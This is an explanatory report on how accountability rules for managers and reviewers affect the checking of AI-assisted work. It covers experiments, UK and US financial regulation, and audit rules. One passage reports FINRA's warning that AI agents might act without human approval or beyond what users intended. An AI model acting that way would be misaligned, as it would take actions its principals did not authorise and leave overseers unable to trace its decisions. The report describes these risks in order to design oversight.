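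Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to correct the AI. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra step led workers to report fewer errors and accept more wrong figures. But workers with the extra step were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%, because they rejected fewer figures that were right. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the workers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

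Whether this trade is acceptable depends on which mistake is worse. In a court filing, missing an invented case is much worse than looking up a real one unnecessarily. A firm would therefore want to make objecting easy, for example by letting a reviewer flag a doubtful citation and send the brief back without having to find a replacement.

The published version of *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that workers' existing attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of their performance. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate. Supervisors may improve checking more by choosing a sceptical reviewer than by offering an ordinary one a bonus. However, the experiment did not randomly assign attitudes, and only some workers answered the survey about them.

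### When a reward changes behaviour but not accuracy

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, began with a model of why a rational person might follow an AI that is worse than they are. The person can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. They accept when

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

Here *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ is the cost of the human's effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a lawyer would be right 95% of the time and an AI tool 90% of the time, and working alone costs the lawyer $500 in effort. If the difference between being right and being wrong is worth $5,000 to the lawyer, the fraction is 10 percentage points. The lawyer then accepts any tool that is right at least 85% of the time, including this one.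 The difference would have to be worth more than $10,000 before working alone became worthwhile.

In this model a larger penalty does reduce excessive reliance on AI. Holstein and colleagues tested a different remedy, which was to pay people extra for independent work. They showed 180 people up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggested label and its confidence, and gave them five minutes to classify as many as they could. The participants fell into three groups of 60:

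- The baseline group earned £0.06 for every correct answer.
- The flat-bonus group earned £0.03 for a correct answer, plus £0.03 if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group earned £0.03 for a correct answer, plus £0.06 for solving it themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence.

The baseline group accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the problem about 51% of the time. The flat bonus reduced this to 13%, and the targeted bonus reduced it to 20%.

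Accuracy hardly changed. It was 64.3% in the baseline group, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report both changes as statistically significant, using tests that gave more weight to some participants. But the differences are very small compared with the variation between people, and an ordinary comparison of groups of 60 would not reliably distinguish them from chance. The evidence for any change in accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for the change in behaviour.

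Part of the reason is that people gamed the bonus by choosing to solve the problem themselves and then submitting the AI's answer anyway. By the researchers' measure, the rate was 45% with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some of the answers that matched the AI's were probably honest, since a person who solves a problem correctly will often agree with the AI. But some participants said they had done it for the money.

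The targeted bonus looked most useful on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI does. Accuracy on those photographs rose from about 50% to 57%, compared with 48% under the flat bonus. The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people got through fewer photographs. Like the cues in the physicians' experiment, it directed effort to the cases where human judgment was most likely to help. A law firm with fixed hours for checking could similarly concentrate on unfamiliar areas of law, or on citations that a second tool cannot confirm. It would still need to check a random sample of the rest, because an AI system can give wrong answers with high confidence.

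### The manager is missing

All of these studies tested people who used the machine themselves. The students, pilots, recruiters and physicians saw the machine's output and had to decide what to do with it. None of them managed someone else who used the machine, and even the co-pilots shared the pilot's task.

The evidence therefore applies fairly directly to a lawyer who signs a brief after using AI. It applies less well to a partner who reads an associate's draft as a colleague's work. It can help a managing partner who never sees the brief choose precautions, but it cannot show whether liability would lead anyone to adopt them.

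Holding a manager accountable affects how AI output is checked only through the people who do the checking, so the effect could be much weaker. An anxious manager might email everyone to verify AI output, but similar instructions failed in experiments by Skitka and by Kupfer and colleagues. Associates may also respond mainly to what they know the manager wants. In the research that Wilkins reviews, accountability worked best when people did not know their audience, but associates know their partner well.

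Liability for managers could also achieve more than liability for the person checking. Managers can give reviewers more time, a better tool or a second opinion from a specialist, none of which a physician in an experiment could ask for. They can also keep these changes in place after the effect of a single warning has worn off. If difficulty limits accuracy as much as Beck and colleagues suspect, those decisions may matter more than how hard any one reviewer tries.

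An experiment could test this by pairing managers with reviewers of AI output. Each manager would decide how much time and training the reviewer got and which items to spot-check. Researchers would tell half of the managers that they would have to justify their team's errors, and separately tell half of the reviewers that they would have to justify their own. Comparing the four combinations would show whether a manager's accountability adds anything when the reviewer is already accountable. The researchers should record the managers' decisions as well as the errors, because a manager who changed nothing and one who chose a useless precaution would produce the same error rate. The teams should work for several weeks, since a manager could adjust little in an hour.

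## Should supervisors answer for results or for how they checked?

Suppose a manager's staff use AI to write 1,000 client reports a year. The AI makes an error in 5% of the drafts, and a proper check catches 90% of these errors. About five errors a year reach clients if staff check every report, compared with about 50 if they check none.

The company could hold the manager responsible for results, which is called outcome accountability, by charging a $1,000 penalty for every error that reaches a client. A diligent manager would lose about $5,000 a year and a negligent one about $50,000, and either could choose how to prevent errors. Alternatively, the company could hold the manager responsible for how they did the work, which is called process accountability. The two would agree on a check, and the company would penalise the manager only for reports that went out without it. The diligent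 manager would then lose nothing, even though five clients received a wrong report.

The law mostly judges supervisors on process. Rule 5.1 requires supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts, and senior managers in British finance must similarly take reasonable steps. Psychologists have tended to favour process accountability too, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

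### The laboratory evidence

Supporters of process accountability often cite a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates. In one experiment, people who were accountable for their process were better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In another, process-accountable participants were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that the participants' overall accuracy did not improve. Better calibration could still help a reviewer of AI output decide which reports need a second opinion.

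De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit of judging people on their method depends on the task. In the first experiment, which De Langhe's thesis, *Contingencies*, describes in detail, 131 students predicted how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly people, and saw the correct score after each of 120 predictions. Half expected to be interviewed about their method, and the other half expected to be judged only on their accuracy. In the simple version of the task, each feature of a phone, such as its colour, added a fixed amount to its popularity. In the complex version, the effect of one feature depended on the others.

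Students who had to explain their method made smaller errors on the simple version of the task than students judged on their results, but the two groups did about equally well on the complex one. A second experiment with 87 students produced the same pattern. On the simple task, the average error on a ten-point scale was 2.46 for students who explained their method and 2.73 for those judged on results, and the benefit went to students with lower scores on a reasoning test. De Langhe argues that having to justify a method encourages people to work out rules, which helps only if simple rules describe the task.

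Confirming that a cited case exists is a simple task in this sense, but judging an AI-written business plan is not, because a price that is reasonable in one market may be a mistake in another. *The Accountable Animal*, a Dutch doctoral thesis, found that process accountability can lower performance on tasks that need intuition or sudden insight.

De Langhe and colleagues had no group without accountability, so their results could mean that process accountability helps or that outcome accountability hurts. Hoffmann and colleagues included such a group in two experiments with 254 people in total. Another group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments, chosen at random, well enough for someone else to reproduce them. This did not improve accuracy on either a simple or a complex task. But everyone earned money for accurate answers, so process accountability may have had little left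 to add.

### A ten-month test

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, which gave people little time to learn from their results. A longer test ran from August 2014 to June 2015, in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

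The researchers taught the same guidelines to the forecasters in the three main groups, then randomly decided what each would answer for. They measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst.

| Group | What its members answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
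|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Process | Following good practice and explaining their reasoning well | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | Both, weighted equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |

Individual forecasters in the outcome group were also slightly more accurate than those in the process group, mainly on questions later in the season. But the process group wrote more persuasive comments. When readers changed a forecast because of a comment, they made it more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the comment came from, so process accountability spread more useful knowledge. Hybrid forecasters were individually about as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group.

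Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as adding links to written forecasts and clicking on news stories. In every group, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate. Yet rewarding people for good practice did not make them more accurate than people who answered for results. Similarly, if a company notices that its best reviewers take detailed notes and then requires everyone to take them, it may get more notes without better reviews.

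The tournament suited outcome accountability because forecasters eventually learned the answer to every question. The manager in the opening example hears only about errors that somebody notices. If clients notice one error in ten, a diligent manager will hear about one every two years, which is too few to learn much from. The forecasters were also accountable for their own judgments, so the tournament does not show how managers would respond to being accountable for their staff's.

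### When the manager knows what the regulator wants

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when accountability improves thinking. Accountability helps most when people know, before making a decision, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is interested in how they reached the decision and if they consider its questions legitimate. Few real arrangements meet all of these conditions. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

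Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) summarise the reasons in *An accountability account*. People who do not know their audience's views examine their own reasoning more critically because they try to anticipate objections. People who know those views tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Those who learn only after a decision that they must explain it look for justifications and excuses.

Much of the laboratory evidence in favour of process accountability may be due to how the experiments were set up. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that people in those experiments usually did not know which methods their evaluators considered good. Employees usually do know, because their company has written its procedures down. The experimenters may also have treated the process group with more respect, by offering them an interview while the outcome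 group often got only a bonus for good results.

A regulator might announce that it will ask every company for its AI policy, its training records and a signed review form for each report. It would have a legitimate reason to ask about process, but managers would know exactly which answer would satisfy it. Their easiest defence would be to produce the documents, whether or not anyone reads the reports. Court rulings can have a similar effect. After *Leiske v. Kidd*, law firms in Delaware know that a policy requiring expert review, together with training records, can help them avoid a penalty.

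*Do the Right Thing*, a study that simulated a meeting about advertising copy, describes how managers who have to justify themselves may favour their own department's preferred way of making decisions, such as data analysis in research or personal judgment in the creative department. This may not improve their decisions.

A regulator should publish its standards, because people need to know what the law requires before they are punished for breaking it. But it can keep secret which work it will examine and what it will ask. For example, it could pick three of last month's reports and ask the manager how the team knew the figures were right. A manager who cannot predict the reports or the questions has a reason to look for weaknesses in all the work.

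### Box-ticking and gaming

The main objection to process rules is that they produce paperwork and signatures without scrutiny, which Patil and colleagues call "cosmetic compliance". Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, add that process rules can divert people's effort from their work to impressing their superiors. An approved procedure also protects everyone who followed it, so nobody has much reason to replace one that does not work. The mainly stylistic edits in *Ringer v. Bank of America* would have satisfied a rule requiring senior review.

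People can game outcome rules too. Tetlock and Mellers cite H. J. Heinz, a food company that paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. A manager who loses $1,000 for every known AI error could blame some errors on humans or discourage staff from reporting them.

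Penalties for bad results may also change which mistakes people make without making them better at spotting errors. For example, a manager could tell staff to throw out any AI draft that looks at all doubtful. Fewer errors would reach clients, but staff would rewrite many reports that had nothing wrong with them.

People often choose between outcome and process accountability based on whether they trust the group being held accountable. In research that Patil and colleagues describe, American liberals tended to want strict outcome accountability for corporate managers' hiring decisions, while conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. When participants learned that people had cheated under such a system, they blamed the system if they trusted the group and the people who cheated if they didn't.

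### Testing whether the check works

A company can plant errors to test whether reviewers check the work before signing it. Someone other than the manager adds a known error to 20 randomly chosen drafts a year and records whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

Suppose a company plants 20 errors in the reports each reviewer receives and expects the reviewer to catch at least 15. A reviewer who properly checks every report and catches 90% of errors will pass about 99% of the time. One who signs every form but checks only half of the reports, and so catches 45% of errors, will pass less than 1% of the time, although both reviewers' signed forms would look identical.

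When a reviewer fails a test by missing planted errors, the manager should answer for what happens next. The reviewer may need more time, better training or a different job, and the manager can usually arrange these. It would also be fairer to penalise the manager for leaving a failing check in place than for every error a reviewer misses.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. The workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were much better at catching invented figures than errors that took expertise to spot, so a test with obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better at checking than they are. The company must also remove any planted error that the reviewer misses before the report goes out. Staff may also resent the tests, since Patil and colleagues cite evidence that monitoring that signals distrust can make people less creative and less willing to help.

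Random re-review avoids the problem of unrealistic errors. A second person repeats the check on a random sample of finished reports without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions. In a sample of 100 reports, a second reviewer who also catches 90% of errors would find an average of four or five errors if nobody had checked the reports before, and usually none if the first reviewer had checked them all.

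In the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, accuracy did not improve even though participants did not know which judgments they would have to explain. But they had to explain their reasoning, and nobody penalised them for a poor method. A re-review should repeat the check rather than ask the reviewer to explain it, because a reviewer may be able to explain a poor check well.

### Frequent errors and rare disasters

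Outcome accountability works well when errors are frequent, visible and individually small. Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between five errors a year and 50, so the company can tell a diligent manager from a negligent one. The manager can afford the penalties and gets enough feedback to improve. They are also free to drop a useless check or buy a better tool. If errors are frequent but clients rarely notice them, the company can recheck a random sample of the work and use that error count instead.

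When disasters are rare, results reveal little about how carefully a manager supervised. Suppose an AI system controls the safety valves at a chemical plant, and the chance of a disaster each year is 1 in 10,000 with careful supervision and 1 in 1,000 with careless supervision. After ten years, 99% of careless managers will still have a clean record. Tetlock and Mellers note that a forecaster can easily be right about rain on a summer day in Phoenix, Arizona, by always predicting none. Until a disaster happens, a reviewer who approves everything the AI does will look just as reliable.

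The threat of punishment is also too weak. A manager who would lose $1 million in a disaster gains an average of only $900 a year from supervising carefully. If the disaster would cost $10 billion in total, the same care prevents an average of $9 million a year in losses. Punishing on results alone would also often punish managers who had done the job well, because if nine in ten managers are careful, almost half of all disasters will happen to careful ones.

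Process accountability is better here because the company can see, before anything goes wrong, whether the manager carried out the check. But an untested process rule is especially dangerous when disasters are rare, since a useless check could go unnoticed for decades. Planted errors, or simulated faults at the plant, give the company regular results to judge the check by. These tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, so different people should design the tests and the check.

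The company must also decide how many false alarms it will accept. Tetlock and Mellers recommend telling people this explicitly, because an organisation may tolerate dozens of false alarms to avoid missing one rare event. A manager who also answers for production targets may hesitate to shut down the plant over a doubtful reading unless the company has promised not to count the shutdown against them.

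Many managers are responsible for both kinds of risk, so they need both systems. Some banks reward traders for good results only if they stay within risk limits, and a trader who breaks the limits can lose their job even after making a lot of money. The manager in the opening example could answer for the error rate in ordinary reports, and separately for running a tested check on the few reports that could ruin a client. Patil and colleagues warn that people with two competing goals sometimes concentrate on one and neglect the other. The check on dangerous reports should therefore be a fixed requirement, so that a low error rate elsewhere cannot make up for skipping it.

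## What happened when other industries named a responsible manager?

British banks, American brokers, and audit firms in both countries must name individuals who answer for other people's work. These rules are older than generative AI, so they have had time to change how people behave. British financial firms tend to say that the rules have helped, but there is little data on whether they have. Researchers have measured results in auditing and found an improvement in Britain but little sign of one in the United States.

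### How the British regime works

Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, in which several large banks failed but few of the people in charge were penalised. The regime started in 2016, and two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

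Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loan applications. The executive in charge of lending is a senior manager under the regime. Before she took the job, the bank had to assess whether she was fit for it, and a regulator had to approve her. A statement of responsibilities records which parts of the business she answers for. Each year, the bank must certify that staff below her whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them. Most employees must also follow conduct rules.

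If the AI system rejects applicants unlawfully, the statement of responsibilities shows who was in charge of lending, but not whether that manager was at fault. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a regulator can act against a senior manager who failed to take the steps reasonably expected of them to prevent a breach in their area. It can also act against a manager who broke the conduct rules, which require managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively.

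The regulator has to prove that the manager fell short. A law Parliament passed in 2013 would instead have presumed senior bankers responsible for a breach unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop the presumption, and Parliament removed it in May 2016, two months after the regime began.

The burden of proof could matter a lot for AI. If nobody can show why a system made bad decisions, or what a sensible manager would have done about it, the regulator may not be able to prove its case. Under the original plan, the same uncertainty would have counted against the manager. That would have given her a stronger reason to keep good records, but also to avoid useful systems she could not fully explain.

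### Few penalties and many opinions

Regulators have publicly penalised few senior managers, and not always for poor oversight. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for his own misconduct in trying to identify a whistleblower.

The case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, is a closer parallel to AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a supplier in the same corporate group, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, and should have obtained more assurance that the supplier was ready.

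A manager who buys an AI system from an outside company is in much the same position as Abarca, and so was Lenden Webb when he believed his sales representative in *Hill v. Workday*. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure. The regulators had also fined TSB £48.65 million, roughly 600 times as much, so the bank had plenty of reason to improve without the personal penalty.

The small number of penalties does not show whether the regime works. Managers may have become more careful because they knew they would be held responsible, or they may have been as careless as before and regulators could not prove it.

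Official evaluations have relied heavily on opinion. When the PRA reviewed the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA supervises those firms, which gave them some reason to answer favourably.

The government heard more complaints when it consulted on cutting the regime's costs. Its response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), summarises 58 submissions, many of them from financial firms and their trade associations. A significant majority wanted to remove the certification of less senior staff from legislation. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought certification reinforced individual accountability below the senior managers.

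The government concluded that several of the legal requirements "don't deliver additional improvements in governance or conduct". That may be right, but the respondents would save money if the government removed those requirements. The response does not compare misconduct, losses or customer complaints before and after 2016, which would be better evidence.

Such a comparison may be possible because the regime took effect in stages, covering banks from 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019. A researcher could test whether justified complaints fell at banks before they fell elsewhere. The results would need careful interpretation because banks differ from insurers in many ways and the pandemic began soon after the last stage.

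### What the 2026 reforms change

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. According to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025), respondents to an earlier call for evidence valued direct accountability for senior managers but found parts of the regime unnecessarily expensive.

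The first changes were modest. For example, the FCA (2026) now lets firms rely on a criminal records check for six months instead of three. The larger changes need legislation. Under the government's plans:

- Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. These managers would have the same duties as the others.
- Certification would leave the legislation, and the regulators could replace it with lighter rules of their own.
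- The regulators, not Parliament, would decide what a statement of responsibilities must contain and when firms must update it.
- Firms would no longer have a statutory duty to report breaches of the conduct rules or to train staff in them, although the regulators could still require both.

The government introduced a bill to do this in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. In July, the law firm newsletter *SMCR+ View* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) said that much would depend on the rules regulators write afterwards, and that the bill could become law by the end of the year unless political changes delayed it.

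The reforms mostly affect the paperwork around the senior manager's duty and leave the duty itself largely unchanged. Ending certification could still matter for AI-assisted work, because some of the people who check an AI system's output may be certified staff. If regulators do not replace the annual assessment, senior managers will have to decide without it whether those people are competent. This would remove a useful prompt for managers who took the assessment seriously, but would change very little for those who treated it as a formality.

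### Who is responsible for a bank's AI?

More than 75% of British financial firms use AI, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, criticised regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about their AI systems and when those managers are accountable for harm.

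The FCA and PRA had told the committee that firms did not need a new senior manager responsible for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But it doubts that other senior managers could escape responsibility by pointing to those two. A manager in charge of insurance claims is still responsible for how the firm handles them when an AI system makes the decisions.

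Davidson (2026) reported that legal experts wanted the FCA to close gaps in its rules that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failures (*FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*). The disagreement is largely about how well managers must understand the AI. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry think it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect them to understand it.

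The FCA's position is easier to defend if understanding an AI system means knowing how often it fails, for whom, and what happens after a failure. A head of lending can learn those things without being able to explain how the model works internally, much as she can manage a valuer without knowing how to value a house. The industry has a stronger point when a supplier keeps its system secret. Addleshaw Goddard notes that detailed checks on such a product may not be realistic. The manager can still test the system's decisions, but may not know that the supplier has changed it since the last test.

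The law firm Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the difficulty with the example of a senior manager who approves an AI system after a successful trial. Advisers have warned that the system will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the manager's firm has taken imperfect precautions. The average time to reach a decision falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the system fails badly and they suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the system, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

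The manager's conduct after the launch seems more important than the decision to approve. Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 500 badly wrong. If a manager has staff recheck 100 randomly chosen cases each week, and the staff can recognise a bad decision, there is a 99.4% chance that they will find at least one in the first week. A manager who instead waited six months for complaints to build up would have allowed 3,000 failures. It would be reasonable to treat these two managers very differently, even though both approved the same system on the same evidence.

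### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could transform personal finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regime still applies to AI but becomes harder to use as people hand over more of the work. He described five roles that a person can have:

| The person's role | What happens | How well the senior managers' regime works |
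|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | Effectively |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI work together | Effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the person decides | Effectively, though the person may need to challenge the AI |
| Approver | The AI prepares an action and the person authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI acts within limits and the person monitors it | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and control is hard to prove |

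The firms that responded wanted to know how to comply with the basic model of accountability, and none wanted to change it. Mills agreed that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could give managers the confidence to adopt more autonomous systems.

He also argued that personal accountability could help even if managers don't check more carefully. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. A senior manager who could be penalised personally may be less willing to make that trade on the firm's behalf. This is plausible, but managers would have to believe that a penalty is likely, and regulators have imposed few.

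Mills was optimistic that the problem might get easier, because future AI systems may be less opaque and better testing tools could help managers show that they took reasonable steps. He was more cautious about the regulator's own work, and recommended that the FCA develop AI that advises its staff or prepares actions for them to approve, but not AI that acts while they observe. He thinks accountability is hardest to exercise in that observer role.

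Mills's assessments are judgments based on consultation, not measurements of how often managers lose control of AI systems. The boundary between his categories may also be less clear in practice, because an approver who authorises every recommendation without reading it exercises less control than an observer who investigates a random sample.

### Does the FCA's guidance settle what is reasonable?

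On 19 October 2026 the FCA responded to the demand for guidance by publishing *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. The examples come from its supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry and its AI testing programmes. They cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to withstand disruption, according to a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins (*FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, LawFuel, 2026). The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

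The law firm Latham & Watkins expects regulators to examine firms' AI use more closely and advises firms to compare their practices with the examples. In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, Rundle (2026) complained that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. In *The Mills Review*, the law firm CMS had already said that how to apply the "reasonable steps" duty to AI was an open question.

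Examples do have advantages over a precise definition. AI systems change quickly, so a detailed list of required steps could soon be out of date. Managers would also know exactly which documents to produce, and process accountability is weaker when people know what their evaluator wants. But a manager facing a personal penalty needs more guidance than one example of a good approach and one of a poor approach, because most firms will fall somewhere in between.

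The FCA could clarify its position by working through cases like Addleshaw Goddard's and saying whether it would act against the manager in each. It could vary one fact at a time, such as whether the manager had rechecked a sample of decisions or had ignored an early complaint. Managers would then learn which facts matter without getting a checklist.

The FCA has since turned to systems that act for themselves in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026. It is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This wider audience reflects a problem Mills identified: a senior manager remains accountable for a system even when parts of its behaviour are outside the firm's control.

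### When audit partners had to sign

Auditing comes closer to a natural experiment. Britain and the United States each introduced a rule requiring the person in charge of an audit to be named, and researchers compared audits from before and after.

An audit partner is a supervisor, much as a partner at a law firm is. Junior staff do most of the detailed testing of a company's accounts. The partner directs them, reviews their work and decides whether the firm should approve the accounts. So these studies provide evidence about managers, which the experiments on automation bias do not.

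British law has required the lead partner to sign the audit report in their own name, on behalf of the firm, for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2008. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li studied what changed when the rule came in, in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (2013). Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so Carcello and Li used several indirect measures.

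One measure was the size of abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as a sale the customer has not paid for. Every company has some, but an unusually large amount for the type of business may mean that managers have manipulated the profit, and a careful auditor should be more likely to object.

After partners began to sign, abnormal accruals fell and companies were less likely to meet an earnings threshold, which managers sometimes reach by adjusting the accounts. Auditors more often issued qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. These changes are all consistent with better audits. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted to be paid for the extra personal risk.

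The American rule was milder. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner of each public company audit on a form that goes into a public database, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report personally. *What's in a Name?* (Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that this improved audit quality in the short term. Li worked on both studies, so the difference in results is unlikely to be due simply to researchers having opposite expectations.

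The American study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies affected by a rule with the change in a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abnormal accruals fall from 6% of assets to 5% at affected companies, and from 6% to 5.1% at similar companies that the rule did not affect. The rule then accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the drop at affected companies. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

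### Why the two countries might differ

Signing may affect people more than being listed. A British audit partner signs a particular opinion while they can still refuse to give it. An American firm names the partner on a separate form, which it usually files after the audit is finished. If this explains the difference, a bank that wants a manager to take an AI system seriously should ask her to approve it personally, not just list her in a directory.

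Naming American audit partners may also have added little to the accountability they already faced. Inspectors from the US audit regulator already examined selected audits, and each client's audit committee already knew who its partner was. Publishing the name gave new information to investors, but not to the people with the most power over the partner's career. Existing accountability may also explain why experimenters saw little effect when they held airline pilots accountable.

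The British improvement may have been due partly to the financial crisis rather than the signature rule. The rule took effect just as companies were failing and auditors had good reason to be more cautious. Comparing British companies with foreign ones would only partly solve this problem, because the crisis affected countries differently.

The American study may also have come too soon to detect an effect. Naming partners publicly could work through reputation, as investors learn which partners have been in charge of bad audits, but this would take years. And abnormal accruals are a crude measure that could miss a real improvement. If a partner insisted on more thorough testing and found nothing wrong, the audit would be better but the accounts would look the same.

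The British result is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that a personal signature helps. The American result makes it unlikely that publishing a name produces a large, quick improvement when the named person is already subject to inspection. Neither study involved AI, and neither shows whether partners responded by supervising their staff differently or by doing more of the work themselves.

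### The American broker's defence

American brokers have worked under detailed supervision rules for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates them under government oversight, requires every firm under Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the law, write down its procedures, and assign each registered broker to a qualified supervisor. There is little before-and-after evidence on whether the rules work, because they apply across the country and have developed gradually.

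The US Securities Exchange Act gives supervisors a defence when the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses them of failing to supervise, provided two conditions are met. There must have been procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have carried out their own duties under those procedures, with no reasonable cause to believe that anyone was ignoring them.

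Suppose a broker uses AI to write to a client, and the message contains made-up past returns for an investment. The firm's procedures require the supervisor to review a sample of messages each week and to investigate complaints. She has a good defence if she did both and this message was not in the sample. She loses that defence if she signed the review form without opening the messages, however good the written procedures were, or if she had seen the broker send similar messages before and did nothing.

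The second condition makes the defence harder to abuse than one that only requires a firm to have a policy. But a weak check can still protect the supervisor if the procedures look reasonable on paper and nobody has tested them with planted errors.

FINRA applies the same rules to AI. In 2024, it reminded firms that their supervisory systems must cover generative AI. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. It said they might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do, recording their actions, and deciding where a person must be involved.

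FINRA has thus extended the duty to supervise to AI agents without changing the basic standard. A broker who breaks the rules can lose their licence, but an AI agent doesn't hold one, so only the firm and the people who run it have an incentive to prevent the agent's errors.

### What a name can do when errors stay hidden

Naming a manager makes it easier to decide whom to blame for a known error, but does much less to reveal errors. Suppose a careful audit partner has a serious failure in 0.5% of audits and a careless one in 2%, and only half of these failures ever become public. If each partner leads five audits a year for ten years, about 88% of the careful partners and 61% of the careless ones will have a clean public record, so investors who looked up a partner's name would usually learn very little.

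Inspection can make naming a responsible manager more useful. An inspector who reads an audit's working papers can see that the partner skipped an important test, even if the company's accounts turn out to be correct. The partner then has a reason to be careful in every audit that might be inspected, not only in those that might end in scandal. Inspectors can do the same for AI-assisted work by rechecking a random sample of decisions. Failures that are rare or hard to detect could also be a problem for proposals to name responsible people in AI laboratories.

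Naming a responsible manager can also settle in advance who must look for errors. One manager might choose an AI system for insurance claims, a second might maintain it, and a third might manage the staff who use it. Each could reasonably assume that another was monitoring its mistakes. If the third manager's statement of responsibilities includes that task, a regulator can ask her for last month's sample of rechecked claims. If she has none, she has failed to do the task, even if no customer has complained.

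## When does liability fall on the wrong person?

Liability falls on the wrong person when it reaches someone who could have done little to prevent the harm, or when it misses people who could have done more. The best-known example involving automation is a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, although the person prosecutors charged bore considerable blame.

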